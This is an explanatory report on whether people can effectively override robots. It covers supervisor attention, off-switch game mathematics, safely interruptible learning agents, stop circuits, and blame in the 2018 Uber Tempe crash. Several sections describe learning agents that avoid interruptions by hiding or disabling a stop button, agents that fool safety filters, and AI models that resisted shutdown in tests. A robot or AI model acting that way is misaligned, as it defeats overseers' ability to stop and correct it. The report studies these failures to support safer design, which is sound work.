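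Experiments that directly test whether output targets discourage people from pressing stop are hard to find, but a study by Roy and colleagues comes close. Its 172 participants worked with two robots while doing a separate mental task, and faster work on that task was associated with poorer coordination with the robots. An employer who rewards only a worker's own output may therefore draw attention away from the robot, although nobody in the experiment had to prevent an accident.

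The robot's pace also matters. In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, 20 people did assembly work with a robot, sometimes leading the work and sometimes following the robot's pace. A later editorial, *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction*, reports that people with more control felt their workload was lighter.

Unclear authority can delay a stop even when nobody is under pressure. Bainbridge warned that when people don't know which tasks the computer is handling, the result is like a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. Two supervisors watching the same arm may each assume that the other will act. *HELP* (2026) describes a clearer division for two people supervising twelve robots. One walks among the robots and can instantly force any of them into human control with a portable keyboard,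 and the other steers that robot remotely. The arrangement was designed for training robots, but a factory could divide the work the same way.

### Whether good design can keep supervisors effective

Bainbridge thought these problems could be fixed, and suggested alarms, simulator practice and a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Recent experiments support parts of this. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a real four-legged Spot robot while also checking images of objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it called for help according to fixed rules, such as when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds. In the third, a trained model called for help when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress alone and a human seemed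 likely to help.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | Not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The trained model produced the best results with fewer interruptions, so a factory shouldn't assume that more alarms mean better supervision. But ten minutes is well short of Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and most participants were novices. The alerts also concerned a robot that had stopped making progress, and a robot can't alert its supervisor to a mistake it doesn't detect.

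People also correct robots well when they take part in the movement. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wearing a grasping robot recovered from most of its errors, with no significant rise in reported workload. This fits Bainbridge's advice to keep operators in practice, but it is weak evidence of how well someone could correct a robot arm while watching from across a room.

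The display can make errors easier to see. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, people checked a robot's report of the objects it had found. They misjudged 9 of 93 cases, and 5 of those came from reports by speech alone. These numbers are too small to show which display is best, but a supervisor can check a picture against the table more easily than a spoken list.

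Design and practice help most with problems that a sensor can detect and responses that people can rehearse, and much less with rare mistakes that trigger no alarm. For these mistakes, a factory can replace some of the watching with an active check, such as closely inspecting 20 casings from the good bin every hour.

An expected drill tests whether supervisors can use the override, but not whether they notice when it is needed. To test that, someone has to plant an occasional error, such as a cracked casing that the arm is programmed to accept. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors rarely, and telling supervisors afterwards which ones were planted, should reduce that risk.

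### A checklist for the supervisor's side

| | What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Everyone who works near the robot, including cleaners and night staff, has pressed its stop. Supervisors have also practised redirecting it. | People point to the wrong button, or send for the one colleague who knows. |
| **Workload** | The supervisor can drop other tasks at once, and help arrives before the robot's decision becomes irreversible. | Alerts queue up, or responses slow down late in the shift or after someone adds a robot. |
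| **Display** | The supervisor can see what the robot is about to do. A sound or vibration draws attention, and the screen identifies the robot. | People walk over to find out which robot is calling, or silence alerts without looking. |
| **Authority** | Each shift has a named person who may override without asking. Anyone may press the emergency stop, and nobody is punished for a false alarm. | People phone a manager before stopping the robot, or the log contains no false alarms at all. |
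| **Drills** | Some drills are unannounced, take place on every shift and include silent errors. | Planted errors get through, or only the day shift has ever taken part. |

If a drill shows that supervisors need five seconds to make a decision but have only four, more training may not be enough. The factory can slow the arm, or have it hold doubtful casings until someone approves them, so that a late response reduces output instead of letting a bad part through. Bainbridge held that the response must be automatic when a dangerous failure develops within seconds and without warning. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

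## Whether a robot that learns will accept being overridden

Even if the supervisor presses the right button in time, an override can fail because the software controlling the robot works against it. An arm that repeats a fixed program won't resist in this way unless a programmer wrote an instruction about the stop button, because nothing else in the program depends on whether anyone presses it. A fault such as a broken wire may still defeat the stop, but the arm won't have broken the wire to avoid being stopped.

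A robot that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal may resist being overridden. If it scores points for every box it delivers, it scores nothing while it is switched off, so a plan that keeps it running can score higher than one that doesn't. This can happen without a survival instinct, as long as the robot can predict that a stop would lose it points and can do something to make a stop less likely, such as driving out of the supervisor's reach. Here, accepting an override means neither blocking the command nor preventing people from giving it.

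### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it isn't sure what would do so. The robot moves first, and it can take an action at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

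Suppose a workshop robot is about to throw out some parts lying on a bench. With probability 0.9 they are scrap, and throwing them out is worth +10. With probability 0.1 they are somebody's half-finished repair, and throwing them out is worth −20. The human knows which they are.

- If the robot acts, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it waits for a human who never errs, it can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

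Waiting is better by 2, because the human prevents the loss of 20 that would otherwise happen one time in ten. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever is on the bench. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. At that error rate, two presses in three are mistaken, but each mistaken press loses 10 and each correct one saves 20, so the losses and savings cancel out. People can therefore be wrong quite often and still be worth waiting for. That matters because real corrections are far from perfect. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during training, and the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

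The two mistakes don't count equally, though. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability f and misses a bad one with probability m, waiting is worth 9 − 9f − 2m. A supervisor who never presses the button leaves the robot with 7, the same as if it had acted alone. A supervisor who wrongly stops more than 22% of good actions makes waiting worse than acting, even if they catch every bad one. So an overcautious supervisor gives this robot more reason to bypass the button than an inattentive one. When someone could be injured, a supervisor should stop the robot even if the risk is low. The robot will have reason to accept the resulting false alarms only if its goal gives the injury as much weight as the supervisor does.

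The robot's confidence matters as well:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate below which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot certain that the parts are scrap gains nothing by waiting, because it gets 10 if it acts and 10 × (1 − e), which is at most 10, if it waits. If it were certain that the parts were a repair, it could switch itself off without waiting. The human's decision is valuable to the robot only as information, and a robot that is already certain has nothing to learn from it. A button pressed at random also provides no information, so with e = 0.5, waiting is worth 3.5, half as much as acting.

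Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. They define the incentive to wait as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. In the workshop, Δ is 2 − 11e. If the human never errs, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

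"The Off-Switch Game" doesn't conclude that a robot should always defer to a human. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers also can't just make the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that badly underrates its own knowledge chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The model also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out for itself what was on the bench, it might disable the switch, look, and then decide.

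### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward can also come to avoid overrides, without reasoning about a switch. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The designers reward carrying more because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent going out, carrying then averages 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

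The human interrupted the robot only to keep it dry, but this changed the task it was learning. A robot that could disable the button might learn to do that instead, for the same reason.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it should neither avoid nor seek interruptions. They treat an interruption as something that temporarily replaces the robot's own choices, not as an event in its surroundings, and ask which learning methods are unaffected by the replacement.

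Two standard methods differ in a single term. Both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move that estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′ actually taken)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the robot got to take it. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. If that action is a forced shutdown, its low value lowers the estimate for whatever the robot did beforehand, such as going outside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, and they fix Sarsa by having it use the action the robot would have chosen itself.

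The proof requires that, early in training, the robot sometimes carries on after someone presses the button, because constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring enough to learn its job. The chance that it obeys rises towards 1 only over time, so the method can't replace an emergency stop. "Safely interruptible" describes what the robot learns and doesn't mean that a person standing next to it is safe.

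Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method could be made safe in this way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that methods which simply search for the behaviour with the highest total reward have an incentive to avoid interventions. The robot may move to situations where people interfere less, for example by hiding, or it may change its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the intervention. Ignoring interventions is also a problem, because a robot that learns to ignore all changes to its actions won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

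Some current training methods deliberately do the opposite of what Orseau and Armstrong recommend. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that gives the robot a negative reward each time a human starts to intervene. This is sensible if people step in only when the robot is doing badly, and it doesn't require their corrections to be very good. But the robot can reduce the penalty either by working better or by staying in situations where nobody intervenes. If interventions fall each month, the factory should check which is happening.

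### Faulty goals and private information

Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the robot's incentive to wait depends on it having the right goal to begin with. Suppose a programmer's sign error makes the workshop robot count the ruined repair as +20 instead of −20. The robot now expects to do good whatever is on the bench, so it regards every press of the stop button as a mistake. This fault removes the robot's reason to obey the button, which people need most when a robot is faulty.

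In Carey's example, one robot in ten has such an error. The worst outcome has a value of -50 and occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome has a value above 2, the human expects a loss whatever orders they give. If engineers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction, the human can expect a gain of 0.9. But the human again expects a loss if the robot can take a route on which the instruction doesn't work.

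Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a properly working robot switch itself off. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the button lowers the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it raises that total even slightly. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

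A robot may also have good reason to bypass a human who makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that is about to run some code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

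| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and block it on the old one. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only with new-system code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The human is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the two share a goal and neither makes a mistake.

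A robot arm often has private information of this sort, since its force sensors may detect a slipping grip that a supervisor across the room can't see. If it could share everything it observed, it could leave the decision entirely to the human. But Garber and colleagues show that with partial communication, or a better-informed human, the best strategy can sometimes have the robot wait less. To the supervisor, this helpful robot would look just like Carey's faulty one, because both go ahead without permission. That seems to me the best argument for a stop that works whatever the robot has calculated.

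Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that having a goal doesn't by itself make a robot resist being stopped. The robot's goals may include respecting what people want, and a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful. In tests, some AI models have resisted shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions have reduced or eliminated the resistance.

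Other proposals rely less on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward can meet all five of the usual criteria for an agent that people can correct. It proposes giving the robot several separate objectives in a fixed order, so that it considers its task only after the safety objectives are satisfied. Programmers would still have to specify the safety objectives correctly.

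### A stop circuit outside the learned controller

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping the stop out of the learned controller. If the button signals a separate safety controller, as on a typical factory arm, the learned software may keep issuing commands, but the motors stop carrying them out, whatever the stop category. Carey reaches a similar design through theory, with a small, simple shutdown module whose code someone can verify and which works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

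The module has to be small because, according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), current tools can't verify robot controllers in which one large model does everything from interpreting images to choosing movements. In the paper's design, a large module receives the images and instructions and passes a short summary to a small one. The small module combines the summary with distance and position readings and chooses the final action.

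Other designs put a filter between the model and the motors. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one that runs about 60 times a second and, when a command is likely to cause a collision, substitutes the nearest safe command. *VLPSA* (2026) adds a collision filter without retraining the model. Like protective stops, these filters aren't overrides. A filter is also less dependable if it is a learned model. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learning agent found actions that fooled such a filter.

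An installation can have several stops that differ in how independent they are. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes an arm that solves a block puzzle using a learned policy. The arm has a physical button that disconnects the power, a software stop, a spoken stop command and an automatic stop triggered by force. The spoken command is a convenient addition, but it is a poor substitute for the button because it works only if software recognises the word.

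Even a perfect stop circuit leaves a robot "stop only", meaning the supervisor can halt it but not redirect it. To send a cracked casing to the right bin, the supervisor needs either a learned controller that will carry out the new decision or a simpler controller that can take over, such as a joystick that bypasses the model.

The circuit also can't correct what the robot has learned. The warehouse robot would still stay indoors on dry days, even with a reliable button. A mobile robot might learn to work in aisles where people seldom stop it, so the button has to be out of its reach, and the robot has to stop if it loses the radio signal. Filters that measure distance would miss a robot delivering the wrong medicine, because it can do that without coming near a collision.

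Cutting the power to a robot that balances on two legs may make it fall. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid and two estimators that predict whether the robot can still stop upright. If either estimator predicts failure, the robot goes into a damped fall instead. In simulation, the controller stopped the robot safely in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from unfamiliar movements. In a separate test, the estimators wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that went on to fail. On the physical robot, the hardest of five movements ended in failure in 28 of 30 attempts.

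A humanoid's stop signal can stay outside the learned controller, but the movements that bring the robot safely to rest may be learned. An assessor has to test those movements at the highest speed the robot will use and keep people far enough away that it can fall without hitting them.

### Robots run by large learned models

Many robots that researchers built in 2025 and 2026 use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movement commands. Developers often train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. A model trained only this way doesn't calculate whether being stopped would reduce its reward, so the off-switch game describes it poorly. It can still carry on when it shouldn't, because its training may never have included being stopped partway through a task.

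In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They let a model begin a task, then handed control to a version of it that had been retrained not to perform that task. Some of the retrained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but they turned it on in nearly every trial when they took over early in the task, and in every trial when they took over midway. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

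The researchers then trained a model to hold still. For every moment in the demonstrations of a forbidden task, they replaced the recorded movement with a command to keep the arm and gripper as they were. They also kept training the model on permitted tasks. After a takeover, it completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of trials, compared with 99.7% for the original model, and the researchers recorded no drops or other physical incidents. In two of the three groups of tasks, its success rates on permitted tasks were 93% and 97%. Without the continued training on permitted tasks, it succeeded at none of them.

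This is a promising way to make a learned controller respond better, but Liu and colleagues used it only for tasks where they had checked that holding still was safe. Holding still can be unsafe, since an arm that stops while holding a tilted jug would go on pouring. The experiment also changed which model was in control, and didn't test whether a model obeys a person who tells it to stop. A factory therefore can't treat a forbidden task in the training data as a substitute for a working override.

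A buyer also cannot assume that a generally capable model is ready for a factory. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 large robot models against 149 industrial criteria, using an AI-assisted review that they checked against expert judgements. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

A buyer can ask the supplier whether the robot keeps learning after installation, and whether its training rewards, penalises or ignores human interventions. An assessor can then run the random withdrawal test with the learned model in control, and repeat it after each model update. Over the following weeks, the assessor can also look for changes in where the robot goes and when people stop it.

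## Who is morally responsible when an overridable robot does harm

According to one simple argument, whether a robot can be overridden determines who is responsible for the harm it does. If someone could have overridden the robot, that person is responsible. If the robot was fully autonomous, nobody could have overridden it, so nobody is responsible.

In this section, someone is "responsible" for harm if it would be fair to blame them for it. This differs from legal liability, which can require a company to pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

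Saying that a person "could have overridden" the robot may mean only that a button existed, yet under this argument, having an override is enough to make that person responsible. The CoCoBot proposal gives the human side both the final decision and the responsibility for it, which is fair only if the person had a real chance to decide.

It also assumes that nobody is to blame when nobody can step in at the end, which is false even for simple machines. A driver who parks on a hill without setting the handbrake can't stop the car once it is rolling, but is still to blame if it hits someone.

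### One accident, two versions

Blaming a supervisor for failing to override a robot is fair only if the supervisor had the authority to do so, knew or should have known that something was going wrong, and had the time and ability to use the override.

Suppose a robot arm moves hot castings from a furnace to one of two cooling racks, A and B. A supervisor can press a button to send a casting to the other rack. The arm's software selects rack B while a worker is cleaning it, and the casting burns the worker's hand.

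In one version, the screen shows ten seconds in advance that the arm will release the casting at rack B, and an alarm warns that somebody is there. The supervisor is standing at the screen with nothing else to do, but finishes a text message before responding. In the other version, the screen shows rack A until one second before the release, when the software switches to rack B without an alarm. The supervisor is watching closely but is still reaching for the button when the casting lands.

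| Condition | Ten seconds and a clear warning | One second and no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | The supervisor may redirect any casting | The same |
| **Knowledge** | The alarm and the screen show the danger | Nothing looks wrong until the last second |
| **Time** | Ample for noticing, deciding and pressing | Too short for a person to respond |
| **Ability** | Trained, free and at the controls | The same, but no response would have worked |

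The supervisor is to blame in the first version but not in the second, although the robot, the button and the injury are the same in both. A job description that makes the supervisor "responsible for the arm" doesn't change this, because it gives the supervisor only the authority.

A missing condition doesn't always excuse the supervisor. A supervisor who muted the alarm because it was annoying wouldn't know about the danger, but their ignorance would be their own fault. If they were instead busy rescuing another robot, the blame would shift towards whoever gave them too many robots to watch.

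Other people may also be to blame, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same injury. In the ten-second version, the integrator had a sensor that could detect a person at the rack but connected it only to an alarm, not to the arm. The supervisor's text message doesn't excuse that decision.

### The responsibility gap

The one-second version is harder if no one seems to have made a mistake earlier either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by machines that learn. Normally, we blame the operator for misusing a machine or the maker for building it badly. But if a machine changes its own rules through experience, neither may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that nobody then has enough control to be fairly held responsible. For example, the arm's software might have learned after installation that switching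 racks at the last moment saves time, a rule no programmer wrote.

Robert Sparrow made a related argument in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. As *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* summarises it, Sparrow rules out every candidate for blame. The programmers can't fully predict or control the weapon, and the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine what it attacks. The weapon can't suffer, so it makes no sense to punish it.

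The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who wrote that summary, thinks such gaps are much rarer than it suggests. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomising algorithm can't predict or control it, but is plainly responsible for the harm it does. So unpredictability alone doesn't create a gap. The machine would also have to act independently of people in some strong sense, and Nyholm argues that today's cars and military robots don't, because people choose their goals, supervise them, and can stop or update them.

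Nyholm compares human-robot collaboration to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we blame the adult, who started the robbery and would give orders if necessary. Similarly, a robot may do nearly all the work in a collaboration while the humans remain responsible.

This answer works well for the learned rack-switching. People decided to let software that was still learning handle hot metal near workers, and they could have stopped the learning or locked the arm out of rack B during cleaning. The answer is less convincing when nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the type of harm, because calling the arrangement a collaboration doesn't give anyone the knowledge they lacked. But bridges and medicines also sometimes fail in ways no careful person could have foreseen, so this problem may not be specific to robots.

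Nyholm also accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots altogether, and leaves open which human in a collaboration is most responsible. Two crashes in 2016 show how companies could agree that humans are responsible but disagree about which ones. Google accepted some of the responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a man died in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

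Another proposal is to share the burden among everyone who benefits. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that users of automated cars can't be expected to watch closely enough to prevent rare accidents. They would hold all users responsible together, through compulsory insurance or a tax. This would compensate the victims, but many people also want to see a wrongdoer punished. John Danaher calls the lack of anyone suitable to punish a "retribution gap". This gap could put pressure on investigators to find a culprit, most easily the person nearest the controls.

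### Meaningful human control

If having a button isn't enough, we need a better account of what control requires. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to make the idea precise enough for engineers to use. They point out that a person "in the loop" may have too little information or too few options, and may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They also note that the person may be unable to respond properly or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

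They propose two necessary conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes the further requirement that this person have a "proper moral understanding" of those actions.

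*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends more on whether the system's behaviour changes along with people's reasons than on whether a person causes each action, so it doesn't require anyone to intervene. The factory has a reason not to put hot metal where somebody is working. If the arm switched to rack A whenever someone approached rack B, it would track that reason without a supervisor. An arm that doesn't respond to people at the racks fails to track it, even if the supervisor has a reliable override button.

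Tracing would fail if the integrator understood the software but not how people cleaned the racks, and the supervisor understood the cleaning but didn't know the software could switch racks. The factory could fix this by making sure at least one person understands both and has accepted the job of keeping the arrangement safe.

An override is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. It can still help, because a supervisor can act on reasons the designers forgot. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) cautions that adding a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

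The difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons count. A production manager wants castings to move quickly, and a cleaner wants time to finish. An arm could respond perfectly to the manager's reasons and still burn the cleaner. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a response to the *relevant moral* reasons, which rules out ignoring the cleaner's safety, but somebody still has to decide how much delay a small risk justifies. The two conditions help identify who should have made that decision, but they don't determine how much delay is justified.

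### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (72 kilometres per hour), and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

News reports called the car fully autonomous. Newsday (2023) described the crash as the first fatal collision involving such a car. In this report's terms, it was a cobot in the override sense, because Vasquez could take control at once by steering, braking or accelerating. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver's seat. These are the main events in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*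 (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around | Looking down |
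| 1.2 | Switches back to "bicycle", recognises an emergency, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as Vasquez takes the wheel | Begins to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

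Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also limited the software's braking to 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. If that wasn't enough to prevent a collision, the software wouldn't brake hard just to make the collision less severe. At the speeds the NTSB reported, stopping in the remaining distance would have taken about 0.86 g, and police measurements showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly.

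#### How much time Vasquez had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The estimate goes as low as 2 seconds because the road bends, and drivers on a bend don't usually look far outside their own lane. The NTSB calculated that once the car reached the straight, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds could still have stopped.

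That calculation understates the time the driver had to react. It subtracts the whole 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed. Allowing for this gives the driver about 0.8 seconds more. But when Vasquez looked up, only about one second was left, too little for her to prevent the collision.

At that moment, Vasquez was in much the same position as the supervisor in the one-second version of the factory accident, but she lacked knowledge and time mainly because she hadn't been watching the road. The NTSB found that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber had trained her for three weeks, and she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous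 mode, so she had the authority and the ability to intervene.

Accounts conflict about what she was looking at. Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been looking at the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction just before the crash. According to Newsday, her lawyers later said that she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone, and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, one of the company's own tools helped distract her, but she would still have looked away from the road for five seconds while her main task was to watch it.

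#### What Uber had decided beforehand

Uber had removed other protections that could have made up for an inattentive operator. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so a real car might have done worse.

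About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or discouraged Vasquez from looking at a phone.

Uber knew at least something of these dangers. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, while testing software that didn't account for such crossings. It rarely reviewed videos of its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in safety management.

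The car clearly failed the tracking condition, because it didn't respond to an obvious reason to slow down. Whether anyone at Uber satisfied the tracing condition is less clear. Engineers understood the braking limits and managers knew about the phones, but the NTSB's account doesn't identify anyone who understood how dangerous the two were together. That is a reason to blame the people who organised the testing, since they could have assigned someone to assess the combined danger.

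Nyholm suggests questions for finding the responsible people in a collaboration, and in the Tempe case the answers identify different people. Vasquez was the person who could take over and was best placed to watch the road. But the car drove according to the preferences of Uber's engineers, who also best understood how it worked. Vasquez supervised from the seat, and Uber supervised through cameras it seldom checked.

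#### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a judgment about who deserved blame.

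Local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county for a decision about charges. Polk (2019), the letter announcing that decision, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no detailed reasons. It also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video of the collision probably didn't show the scene accurately. According to 12News, Uber settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash.

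*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that such a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

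### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human with little real control takes the blame for an automated system's failure. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

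A supervisor whom the factory punished after the one-second accident would be a clear example, because the override would have given them almost no control over the casting but made them look responsible. A company could even install an override to make an operator look responsible, by adding a button that nobody can use in time and requiring the operator to stay alert.

Vasquez fits the description only partly. She could have had several seconds to react, and streaming a television show is worse than letting one's mind wander. It seems fair to blame her for that. But Uber relied on a person to do something that attention studies had long shown people do badly. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This reduces her blame somewhat and increases the company's, because an employer should plan for predictable lapses.

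In a statement attached to the report, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also accused Uber of "complacency". The cars had performed well, so the company decided it could do without the second person. Vasquez and Uber had made similar mistakes, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

The crumple-zone idea therefore explains how blame was distributed in Tempe better than it explains Vasquez's own conduct. It gives good reason to look beyond the operator, though it is a poor defence for an operator who had a fair chance to act. *The Dawn of the AI Robots* (Tóth, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) proposes that accountability spreads across more people and institutions as robots make more decisions and the moral stakes rise. Perhaps accountability should be spread this way, but only one person was held responsible in the Tempe criminal case.

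### What experiments on blame can show

Furlough, Stokes and Gillan tested whether a robot's autonomy changes whom people blame. They showed 164 people descriptions of workplace accidents involving a human and a robot. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* reports that participants usually blamed the human when the human was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot when it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it.

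The researchers' summary is more moderate. People blamed a non-autonomous robot almost as little as they blamed circumstances such as the surroundings, and blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human. Describing the robot as autonomous therefore greatly increased its share of the blame, but people still blamed the human.

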